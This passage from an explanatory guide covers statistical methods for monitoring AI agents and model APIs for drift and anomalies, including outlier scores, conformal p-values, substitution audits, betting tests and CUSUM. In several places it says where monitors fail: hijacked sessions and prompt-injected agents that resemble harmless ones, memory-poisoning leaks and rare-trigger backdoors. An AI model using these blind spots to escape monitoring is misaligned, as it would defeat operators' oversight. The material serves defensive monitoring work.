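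The rank-based test needs the model's internal probabilities, so it works only when the operator can run a trusted copy. An operator who still has an agent's old version could apply the same ranking idea to session length or cost. They would run the old version many times on each task in a test environment and rank the new version's result among those runs. This would remove variation between tasks, but a hundred agent runs cost far more than generating a hundred short texts.

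### Which test suits which data

The experiments above used images and single texts, not sessions of tool calls, so they give only indirect support for choices about agents.

| Data | Reasonable first choice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Session length, cost or another single number | KS | Changes that affect few sessions |
| A few features, such as word count and sentiment | KS on each, with a Bonferroni correction | Changes in how the features combine |
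| Shares of each tool | MMD with a same-tool kernel, or a chi-squared test | Changes in order |
| Sequences of tool calls | MMD with a kernel that counts shared transitions or longer runs | Changes in arguments |
| Embeddings | MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth | Small changes confined to a few dimensions |
| Short responses to fixed prompts | MMD with a Hamming kernel | Some changes in how tokens combine |
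| Responses from a model the operator can also run | The rank-based test | Very light compression |

KS is the better starting point when the operator can name a few numbers that matter. It takes little compute, its threshold comes from a formula, and the operator can start investigating with the feature that raised the alarm. MMD is more useful when the change could be anywhere in a text or sequence, provided the operator chooses the kernel before looking at the new data. Trying several kernels and reporting the one with the smallest p-value would raise the false-positive rate, just as testing 384 coordinates without a correction would.

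## How do density-based scores pick out a single unusual session?

Density-based scoring gives each session its own score, which is high when few baseline sessions are nearby. KS and MMD give one result for a whole set of sessions, so they are poor at finding a single strange one. One session in 1,000 can move a cumulative share by at most 0.001, while the critical KS gap for two sets of 1,000 is about 0.06.

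The mean surprisal of a sequence of tool calls is one outlier score. Six others are commonly used for lists of numbers, such as embeddings or tool counts.

### Six scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a session x is from the baseline's mean, relative to the baseline's own spread:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If longer sessions normally cost more, a long, cheap session scores higher than a long, expensive one. The formula requires more baseline sessions than coordinates, so 384-number embeddings require at least 385 sessions, and many more for a stable estimate.

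The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is a simpler score. Software measures the distance from the new session to every baseline session and takes the k-th smallest. This requires no assumption about the baseline's shape, but the score depends on k.

The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for some parts of the baseline being denser than others:

LOF(x) = average local density of x's k nearest neighbours / local density of x

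A session's local density is 1 divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. If the session is closer to a neighbour than that neighbour's own k-th nearest neighbour is, the local outlier factor (LOF) uses the longer distance instead, to reduce noise. An LOF of about 1 means the session's surroundings are as dense as its neighbours', and an LOF of 2 means they are half as dense.

An isolation forest consists of many random trees. To build one, software takes a sample of the baseline, picks a random coordinate, and cuts the sample at a random point between the lowest and highest values. It repeats this on each part until every session is alone. A new session then follows the same cuts, and the score is:

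s(x) = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the session, and c is the typical number for the sample size. With 256 sessions per tree, c is about 10.2, so a session that needs only four cuts scores 0.76 and a typical one scores 0.5. All the cuts fall within the baseline's range, so if the longest baseline session made seven calls, cuts on call count can't separate a session with 1,000 calls from one with seven.

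Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each baseline session and averages their heights at x:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

The score is the negative logarithm of this density. The kernel K is usually a normal curve, and its bandwidth matters as much as it does for MMD.

Finally, a model can learn to compress baseline sessions into fewer numbers and rebuild them. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original session and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Principal component analysis can do this, as can an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle layer. The model should rebuild familiar sessions well and unfamiliar ones badly, but only if the middle layer has a suitable width. In *AegisUI*, a study of tampered interfaces, Uddin and Hajira (2026) compressed 18 measurements into 4, 8 or 16 numbers. They chose eight because the autoencoder rebuilt even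 harmless cases badly with four and rebuilt attacks too well with 16.

### A rare task and a familiar-looking attack

Suppose each session of the office assistant has an embedding of just two numbers. The baseline has four sales summaries, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and two tax filings, at (10, 0) and (10, 2). The operator scores three new sessions.

| New session | Mahalanobis | Third-nearest distance | Second-nearest distance | LOF, k = 2 | Kernel density score |
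|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sales summary at (1, 1) | 0.63 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| Harmless tax filing at (10, 1) | 1.27 | 8.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.44 |
| Unfamiliar task at (4, 1) | 0 | 4.12 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 5.43 |

The kernel density column uses normal curves with a standard deviation of 1.

With k = 3, the harmless tax filing gets the highest anomaly score and the hijacked session gets the lowest. The baseline has only two tax filings, so the filing's third-nearest neighbor is a sales summary 8.06 away. Any threshold low enough to flag the hijacked session would also flag the harmless filing.

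Using the second-nearest session fixes the tax filing's score but doesn't help much with the attack. An ordinary summary at (1, 1) would get the same scores as the hijacked one, whichever method the operator chose. The operator could separate them only with a representation that puts them at different points, for example by recording the recipient.

The baseline sessions form two separate clusters, so the overall mean falls between the clusters. The unfamiliar task lies exactly at that mean, which gives it a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no baseline session is within two units of it.

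### Turning a score into a p-value

A raw score of 8.06 means little by itself. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to convert any outlier score into a p-value by ranking it against baseline sessions that the operator did not use to build the score:

p = (1 + number of held-out sessions that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of held-out sessions. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. With 999 held-out sessions, a new session that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible. If 24 of the held-out sessions score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.025.

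If the new session is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its p-value is at or below 0.001 no more than 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 harmless sessions a day, a cut-off of 0.001 would still raise about ten false alarms a day. Reducing this to one a day would take a cut-off of 0.0001 and 9,999 held-out sessions.

As with the surprisal threshold, this is only an average over possible held-out sets. With a particular set of 999, the long-run average could easily range from less than one alarm a day to about 37. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of possible held-out sets, but these have less power.

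An operator who reviews sessions in daily batches could instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than rα/m, and flags the sessions with the r smallest p-values. All the p-values depend on the same held-out sessions, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits the share of false alarms on average.

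This method needs a lot of held-out data, though. With 10,000 sessions a day, a target of 10% false alarms and a smallest p-value of 0.001, it can flag either at least 100 sessions or none. To flag one session on its own, it would need a p-value of 0.00001, which takes 99,999 held-out sessions.

Combining the day's p-values to test whether the batch contains any outliers is riskier. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that the method's false-positive rate approaches 20.5%, instead of the intended 5%, when there are three times as many new sessions as held-out ones.

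Ranking controls the number of false alarms, but it doesn't change which sessions score highest, so rare legitimate tasks may account for most of those alarms. The operator could rank tax filings only against other tax filings. But with 30 held-out filings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03, which is too high for daily use on thousands of sessions.

### Why distances lose contrast

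Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which makes the distances between sessions more alike. If all coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random sessions in two dimensions averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 384 dimensions, the average rises to 27.7, but the standard deviation is still only about 1. The nearest of 1,000 baseline sessions is then typically about 25 away, not much closer than the farthest, which is just over 30 away.

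When there are many dimensions, an unusual value in one coordinate has little effect on a session's distance from other sessions. Shifting a session by three standard deviations in one coordinate adds 9 to its expected squared distance from the others. In two dimensions, this raises the squared distance from 4 to 13. In 384 dimensions, the squared distance rises from 768 to 777, so the distance increases only from 27.7 to 27.9. A shift of half a standard deviation in all 384 coordinates is easier to detect because it adds 96 to the squared distance, which raises the distance to 29.4.

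The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, so the embeddings behave as though they had fewer dimensions. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites the loss of contrast in high dimensions as a weakness of distance-based methods, but nearest-neighbour methods were among the most reliable of the eight detectors it compared on text embeddings.

### When unfamiliar inputs look likely

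An unusual session may not have a low probability density. Evidence for this comes from generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that likelihood, the density a model gives to an input, could not reliably identify data like the training data. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

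*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that the highest-density region may contain almost none of the data. In the 384-dimensional example, density is highest at the centre, but nearly every session lies 18 to 21 units from it. A session exactly at the centre would have the highest possible density and still be unlike any baseline session. The paper's test therefore checks whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, and treats unusually high ones as suspicious too.

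*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images tend to receive high likelihoods, and it adjusts each image's score for its complexity.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raised a more basic objection, which applies even if the model's density is exactly right. Density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. Squaring it loses no information, but the squared value has a density of 5 at 0.01 and 0.5 at 1. A rule that flags low density would now flag values near 1, although the sessions haven't changed.

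*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) offers a later explanation. When data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, a model can give a region very high density even though the region is so thin that it contains almost no probability. The paper identifies such regions by combining likelihood with an estimate of the local number of dimensions. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the causes as unresolved. Most of this evidence comes from images, so it is unclear how often the problem affects agent sessions.

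### Evidence from text embeddings

Xiao and Fan's *Text-ADBench* compared detectors as well as encoders. The first results column averages each detector's AUROC over all embeddings and datasets. The second uses whichever embedding worked best on each dataset.

| Detector | All embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.783 | 0.882 |
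| Third-nearest neighbour | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| Kernel density | 0.734 | 0.893 |
| Principal components analysis | 0.717 | 0.859 |
| Isolation forest | 0.680 | 0.805 |

The second column overstates the performance an operator can expect, because finding the best embedding requires labelled anomalies. The first column is more realistic, and it shows no clear winner among the top three methods. Nearest-neighbour distance is a sensible first choice because it needs no training. The isolation forest does noticeably worse, perhaps because each cut uses only one coordinate. Xiao and Fan did not test Mahalanobis distance.

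Asking a language model to score the texts directly worked better only for film reviews. Across all datasets, the better language model averaged an AUROC of 0.559, compared with 0.811 for the best combination of embedding and detector.

An anomaly in this benchmark is a text from a different category. For example, psychology abstracts are normal and abstracts from other sciences are anomalies. Anomalies make up between 12% and 62.5% of the test texts. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticises similar proportions in time series benchmarks because they blur the line between anomaly detection and ordinary classification. The proportion of anomalies does not affect AUROC, but it does affect the share of alarms that are correct.

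Cao and colleagues reduced the anomalies to about 3% of each dataset. AUROCs were above 0.8 for many combinations of encoder and detector on spam, but rarely exceeded 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language. The spam messages formed compact clusters, while the hateful and offensive texts were scattered among the normal ones. These scattered texts pose the same problem as the hijacked summary at (1, 1).

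### Detectors trained on harmless agent behaviour

Three studies from 2026 trained models on harmless examples of agents' work. Uddin and Hajira tested an autoencoder on interfaces that an agent might generate, such as forms and buttons. Advani's Trajectory Guard checks an agent's plan by reconstructing its steps and comparing it with the task. *Skynet*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, scores whole sessions by their distance from groups of harmless ones.

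| Detector | Harmless test cases | What counted as an anomaly | False-positive rate | Anomalies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Uddin and Hajira) | 600 synthetic interfaces | 200 tampered interfaces | 6.5% | 74% |
| Trajectory Guard (Advani) | 1,000 plans | 836 plans with wrong steps added by GPT-5 | About 5% | 91% |
| Skynet (Zhang and colleagues) | 562 sessions | 808 unsafe or failed sessions from other benchmarks | 0.9% | 89% |

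Advani does not report a false-positive rate, but the precision, the share of anomalies found and the sizes of the test sets imply one.

Uddin and Hajira set the autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of its errors on the harmless training examples, so they could expect a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The actual rate of 6.5% may partly be chance, but thresholds set on training data also tend to be too low, as with surprisal scores. An isolation forest found only 87 of the 200 tampered interfaces, but a quarter of its training examples were attacks, which probably made attacks look less unusual. A classifier trained on labelled attacks found 148 and raised three false alarms, while the autoencoder found 147 and raised 39.

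Trajectory Guard compresses each plan into 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. It also learns to place each plan close to its own task and far from other tasks. Advani trained it on 5,752 good plans but chose the threshold using plans with inserted errors, so an operator with only a harmless baseline could not choose a threshold the same way. Long plans were harder to compress, and false alarms became more common in plans longer than ten steps.

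Advani ran standard detectors on averaged embeddings. The same calculation implies that one of them, the isolation forest, flagged about 78% of the good plans and 70% of the altered ones, which is worse than guessing.

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two other datasets. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failed sessions from Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems. But neither test set included harmless sessions, so we can't tell from these figures whether Trajectory Guard detected the attacks and failures or just flagged data in an unfamiliar style.

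Skynet represents each session as a graph of steps, linked by their order, handovers between agents and the flow of data. Zhang and colleagues trained two neural networks on 4,494 harmless sessions, one for the type of each step and one for the graph's structure. The networks learned to place each session near harmless variants of it, such as one with independent steps reordered, and away from slightly broken ones, such as one with too many retries in a row. Skynet then sorts the harmless sessions into 150 groups and scores a new session by its squared distance to the nearest group's centre.

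The harmless sessions all came from one source, which covers simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, while the anomalies came from three other benchmarks. Skynet found every anomaly in two of those benchmarks, including all 17 types of ordinary failure in one. A competing detector, GUARDIAN, also found every anomaly in those two, with one false alarm. Results this good suggest that differences between the sources made the task easy. Household tasks and shopping appear among both the harmless sessions and the anomalies, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because the recordings came from different projects. Scoring harmless sessions from the same benchmarks as the anomalies would show whether the detectors were picking up differences between the sources.

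On the third benchmark, ATBench, Skynet detected 83% of the anomalies overall but only 74% of the sessions with planted instructions (indirect prompt injection). Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to how closely those sessions resemble harmless ones. The false-positive rate is uncertain because there were only five false alarms among 562 sessions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.1%.

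Zhang and colleagues also tested their system with one centre instead of 150. The share of anomalies found fell from 95% to 66%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.7%. This supports the point from the two-cluster example that a single centre describes varied work poorly. The full system found 89% in the main experiment on the same data, so some of its results vary by several percentage points between runs.

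A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless sessions researchers include. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) covers a different kind of detector, which looks for attacks planted in an agent's stored memory. Its first false-positive rate came from attacked sessions in which a defence had prevented any data theft. In a follow-up with 4,360 ordinary sessions, the rate depended mainly on how often the task made the agent recall something and then send a message. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that leaks a stored secret, and only the recipient differs.

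## How many samples are needed, and how can a test run every day?

A test needs more samples when it checks for many kinds of change at once, when a change affects only some sessions, and when the observations depend on one another. False alarms also accumulate when the test runs every day.

### Watching one tool or fifty

Suppose an agent has 50 tools, and the operator compares a sample of 500 tool calls from March with 500 from April. If the share of calls to a file-deletion tool rises from 1% to 3%, the operator can expect about 5 of those calls in the March sample and 15 in the April sample.

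If the operator had decided beforehand to test only deletions, the expected difference in standard errors would be:

0.02 / √(0.01 × 0.99/500 + 0.03 × 0.97/500) = 2.26

The observed value varies around 2.26 with a standard deviation of about 1, and the test raises an alarm above 1.96, so its power is about 0.6.

A chi-squared test on all 50 tools adds up the differences for every tool. If nothing has changed, the total averages 49 and exceeds 66.3 only 5% of the time. The extra deletions add about 5 to the average, which gives a power of 0.13. The operator would need about 2,100 calls per month to raise the power to 0.6. Fifty separate tests with a Bonferroni correction do no better, because each has a power of roughly 0.12 for its own tool.

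In return, the chi-squared test has the same power whichever rare tool triples its share, while the test on deletions would miss a rise in any other tool. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and Póczós, 2014) makes the same distinction between tests for any difference, such as MMD, and tests for one kind of difference, such as a shift in the average.

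### When only a few sessions change

Suppose that in April a share r of sessions comes from a different source, such as a hijacked agent, and the rest are as before. The average of any measurement then moves by only r times the difference between the two sources. MMD is the largest such movement over a class of functions, so it shrinks in the same proportion:

MMD²(March, April) = r² × MMD²(March, new source)

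When nothing has changed, the estimate of MMD² still varies by chance, by an amount proportional to 1/n for n sessions per month. A change is detectable only if r² is large compared with 1/n, so the number of sessions needed grows as 1/r².

Detecting an event that never occurs in the baseline takes far fewer sessions. If the event occurs in a share r of new sessions, the probability that none of n sessions contains it is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the event has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3/r sessions.

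The table assumes that 50 sessions per month would be enough to detect the change if every April session came from the new source.

| Share of altered sessions | Comparing distributions (50/r²) | Waiting for a new event (about 3/r) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 50 million | 2,995 |

If 0.1% of sessions are altered, 2,000 sessions a day will include about two altered ones. A search for new events would probably find an altered session within a day and a half, while collecting 50 million sessions would take 68 years. But the search works only if the altered sessions contain something that is recorded in the data and absent from the baseline. It also flags harmless new events, which are common in varied work.

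### Detecting a partly substituted model

A provider that answers only some requests with a cheaper model dilutes the evidence in the same way. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, developed at TokenRhythm Technologies.

The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and scores each of the provider's responses by how improbable it is under that copy, compared with a typical response. Honest providers may use a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is, and this shifts all the scores together. API-TAIL therefore picks the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the responses that still score more than three standard deviations above typical. The alarm threshold comes from simulated honest services with 16 to 19 different configurations. For 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 of these high-scoring responses.

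The table gives the power for short responses from services that claim to run Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Share of requests | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release) | 5% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release) | 10% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release) | 25% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model) | 5% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
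| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model) | 10% | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model) | 25% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results fit the 1/r² rule well. Halving the share from 10% to 5% should require four times as many requests, and 400 requests at 5% do have about the same power as 100 at 10%. Their power differs by at most 0.11 in all 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and response length tested. Power is clearly lower with 200 requests at 5% than with 100 at 10%, though the two would match if the requirement grew only as 1/r.

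API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 ordinary honest services. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' MMD test had no power with 200 requests and a 10% substitution share, because its threshold had to allow for every honest configuration and a change of temperature can shift the whole distribution more than a 10% substitution does. But API-TAIL's power never exceeded 0.07 when the previous release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long responses, even with 400 requests and a 25% share.

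### Two cheaper tests of the model

A tester can also use fewer samples by making each observation less noisy. Before a language model chooses a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these log-probabilities. They repeat this ten times, average the values for each token, and compare the averages with earlier ones in a permutation test.

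They tried the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, some only a single training step from the original. The method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' MMD test on 50-token responses. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log-probabilities.

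*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT, a test that needs only the model's output. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable next token. For some prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing. To find prompts with such ties, B3IT sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers.

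If two tokens are exactly tied, three requests will return the same token a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. B3IT therefore combines the results from five prompts, with three requests each. On a larger set of altered models, it reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best MMD variant reached 0.61 for the same money.

Both benchmarks assume that every request goes to the altered model. The B3IT paper cites a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak and went unnoticed for weeks. On average, such a fault would affect only 2 or 3 of B3IT's 15 requests. Both methods are a cheap way for an operator to notice that a supplier has changed the model, but they test only the model behind an agent, so they can't show that planted instructions have hijacked the agent.

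### Calls from the same session

Calls in the same session share a task, so they provide less information than the same number of independent calls. The effective sample size is:

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of calls, m is the number per session, and ρ is the correlation between two calls in the same session. If 2,000 calls come from sessions of 20 calls each and ρ is 0.2, they are equivalent to 2,000/4.8, or about 417, independent calls.

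The formula follows from the variance of a session's total. For m independent calls, that variance is m times the variance of one call. Correlation adds a term for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of calls, which multiplies the total's variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The operator needs more sessions, because making each one longer adds little information. A session of 20 calls gives about as much information as 4.2 independent calls, and even an endless session would give only as much as 1/ρ, or 5.

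Ignoring the correlation between calls in a session can cause many false alarms. Suppose the 500 calls per month in the deletion example come from 25 sessions of 20 calls, with the same correlation. The true standard error is then 2.2 times what the formula for independent calls gives, so a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would raise a false alarm about 37% of the time. Shuffling whole sessions in a permutation test largely corrects the false-positive rate, but the power to detect the extra deletions falls from 0.6 to roughly 0.18.

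### Testing every day

An operator who runs a test every day with a 5% false-positive rate should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for a combined 43 years, which amounts to about 375,000 comparisons. At the same 5% rate, they would have had nearly 19,000 false alarms.

They avoided this by raising an alarm only when the test statistic exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, though one said it makes changes regularly. There is no way to tell how many real changes the rule missed.

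The B3IT trial tested 53 services daily for 23 days. A change counted only if the difference from the baseline stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. This rule flagged eight services. For one of them, the public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests to an entirely different model. Requiring a change to persist filters out brief fluctuations, but it delays every alarm by several days.

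For a year of daily tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.05/365, or 0.00014. A permutation test needs at least 7,299 shuffles to reach a p-value that small. With 500 independent calls on each side, the lower cut-off reduces the power of the test on deletions from 0.6 to about 0.05.

This correction is especially wasteful when a change lasts, because each day's test ignores the evidence from previous days. If the operator instead pooled all the data since the baseline and repeated an ordinary test each evening, the overall false-positive rate would climb well above 5%, because each test is another opportunity for a small p-value to arise by chance.

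### Testing by betting

Testing by betting accumulates evidence and allows the operator to check the result at any time. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use it to compare an original model with a modified one. The tester bets imaginary money that the two models behave differently:

1. The tester starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next outputs, the tester chooses a function φ that gives every possible score a value between −½ and ½. The aim is to give higher values to the scores that the original model tends to get.
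3. Both models answer the same prompt, and a program scores the original's answer as b and the modified model's answer as b′. The tester multiplies the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the tester raises an alarm. Otherwise, the tester can improve φ using all the data so far and bet again.

Suppose the office assistant's old version writes pushy emails 2% of the time and its new version 10%. The operator sets φ to 0.1 for an ordinary email and −0.1 for a pushy one. When only the new version's email is pushy, which happens for 9.8% of prompts, the operator's wealth is multiplied by 1.2. When only the old version's email is pushy, which happens for 1.8%, it is multiplied by 0.8. Otherwise, it stays the same. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the wealth typically reaches it after about 216 prompts.

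If the versions behave identically, the factors 1.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the expected wealth stays at 1 however the operator bets. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, an operator who stopped there would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20. This result is called Ville's inequality.

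Most updates change a model's behaviour slightly, so Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. They define the distance between two models as the largest difference in average φ that any function in their chosen class of neural networks can produce. The test then looks only for distances greater than ε, by making each bet a little less favourable:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + φ(b_t) − φ(b′_t)) / e^ε

Here W_t is the wealth after t prompts. If the true distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. This is never more than e^ε, so the expected wealth still can't grow.

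To test the method, Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models on unsafe answers, saving ten versions of each during training, and compared the toxicity of the original and altered models' texts. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more altered versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. The 24 runs per model are weak evidence for that low rate by themselves, but the test's mathematical guarantee supports it.

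They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as describing computer code in words. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected each one in every run at low tolerances. The test detected changes less often as the tolerance ε approached the estimated distance between the models, as it should. At each of two tolerance settings, the test flagged one model in 3 of 24 runs although its estimated distance was within the tolerance. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, three or more false alarms in 24 runs would occur about 12% of the time at any one setting, so this could be chance.

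Choosing the tolerance ε is difficult. Richter and colleagues' distance estimates kept growing as they added data, so a tolerance based on a small sample may be too strict. They based one tolerance on the difference between two ordinary settings of the same model, which is easier to justify than an arbitrary number. In a translation experiment, they set the tolerance to the size of the change caused by adding examples to Llama 3's prompt. The test then flagged a much better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

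The test can find only changes that the scoring program measures. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that a rare phrase activates. Ordinary prompts would almost never trigger such a backdoor, so its effect would be diluted by normal outputs.

### CUSUM and the cost of quiet days

Another weakness of a long-running test is that the bettor loses wealth until the agent changes. Suppose the operator summarises each day in one number, x, which has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 before the change and 1 after it. A suitable bet multiplies the wealth by e^(x − 0.5) each day. On average, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.5 a day before the change and rises by 0.5 a day after it, so each day before the change delays detection by about a day.

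CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have long used it in control charts, which track whether a process remains stable. For the same daily figure, the sum is:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − 0.5)

The operator raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how this relates to betting. CUSUM makes the same bets, but the bettor gets new money whenever their wealth drops below 1, so old losses no longer delay an alarm.

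The free money also means that CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the agent never changes. It can therefore limit only how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever raising one. Their frequency is measured by the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm. Shin and colleagues prove that if the bets are fair and the wealth threshold is 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α observations.

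The table compares the methods on the daily figure, assuming independent, normally distributed days.

| Method | False alarms if nothing changes | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at 5% | About 18 a year | 4 days |
| Daily test corrected for 365 tests | 5% chance of any in a year | 240 days |
| Betting, change on the first day | At most 5% chance of any, ever | 7 days |
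| Betting, change after 30 quiet days | At most 5% chance of any, ever | 37 days |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | One about every 336 days | 8 days |
| CUSUM, h = 5.8 | One about every 2,100 days | 12 days |

CUSUM is the best of these for continuous monitoring. Betting without the top-ups suits a check that starts at a known time, such as the release of a new model.

The value h = 4 depends on the data being normally distributed. To guarantee 336 days without knowing the distribution, an operator would set the wealth threshold to 336, which corresponds to h = 5.8. In this example, that adds four days of delay. The bets must still be fair, but ensuring this can require very little information. Shin and colleagues tracked a basketball team's winning or losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before the change. With a threshold of 1,000 games, their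 method detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season.

The average run length is measured in observations, not days. If an operator updates CUSUM after each of 2,000 daily sessions and uses a threshold of 336, the guarantee is only that false alarms will be at least 336 sessions apart on average, or about four hours.

### Bets that learn

Betting can also reduce the number of extra samples needed to test for many kinds of change at once. Zhou and colleagues adjust the bets using what past data show about the direction of the change, so the test starts broad and becomes more sensitive as evidence accumulates. Their method compares each new output with the average over a fixed set of outputs from before the change, so the old model doesn't need to run in parallel. The guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as this set grows, but 30 outputs were enough in their experiments. On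 three real streams of text and images, including one from a clinical note-taking system, the adaptive bets found changes faster than fixed bets with the same average run length. The theory assumes independent observations, so an agent's operator should place one bet per session instead of one per tool call.

Researchers have begun to apply sequential tests within a single session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which scores each step and multiplies together the evidence across steps that the session resembles past failures rather than past successes. E-valuator needs labelled examples of both. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to several measures of surprise in tool-using agents.

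*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports less encouraging results. On a replayed stream of sessions, with the overall false-positive rate limited to 5%, the best detector found only 6.7% of the changes, hardly more than chance. The researchers also developed detection rules on conversations with GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another measure detected 11 and 16, respectively, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations with each model. An operator who switches to a new model should therefore set the thresholds again using stable sessions from that model.

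## How can a changed agent be told from changed work?

What an agent does depends partly on what people ask it to do. Suppose an agent uses the shell, a tool that runs system commands, in 80% of coding tasks and 5% of email tasks. In March, half of its tasks are coding and half are email, so it uses the shell in 42.5% of tasks. In April, coding rises to 70% of tasks and shell use rises to 57.5%, although the agent hasn't changed. With 200 tasks a month, an ordinary two-sample test at the 5% level would raise an alarm about 86% of the time.

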